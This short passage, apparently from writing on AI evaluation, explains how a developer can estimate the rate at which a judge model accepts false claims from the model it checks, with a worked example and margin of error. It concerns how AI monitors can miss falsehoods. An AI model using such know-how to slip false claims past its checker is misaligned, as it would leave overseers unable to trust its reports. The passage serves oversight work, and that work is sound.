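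It is therefore worth measuring how often a judge accepts false claims from the model it will check. A developer can estimate this rate, a, by labeling a few hundred of that model's claims and counting how many of the false ones the judge accepts. If 40 of 200 claims are false and the judge accepts 8 of those 40, a is about 0.2, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way. Falsehoods that the developer invented, or that another model wrote, would not give the right figure.
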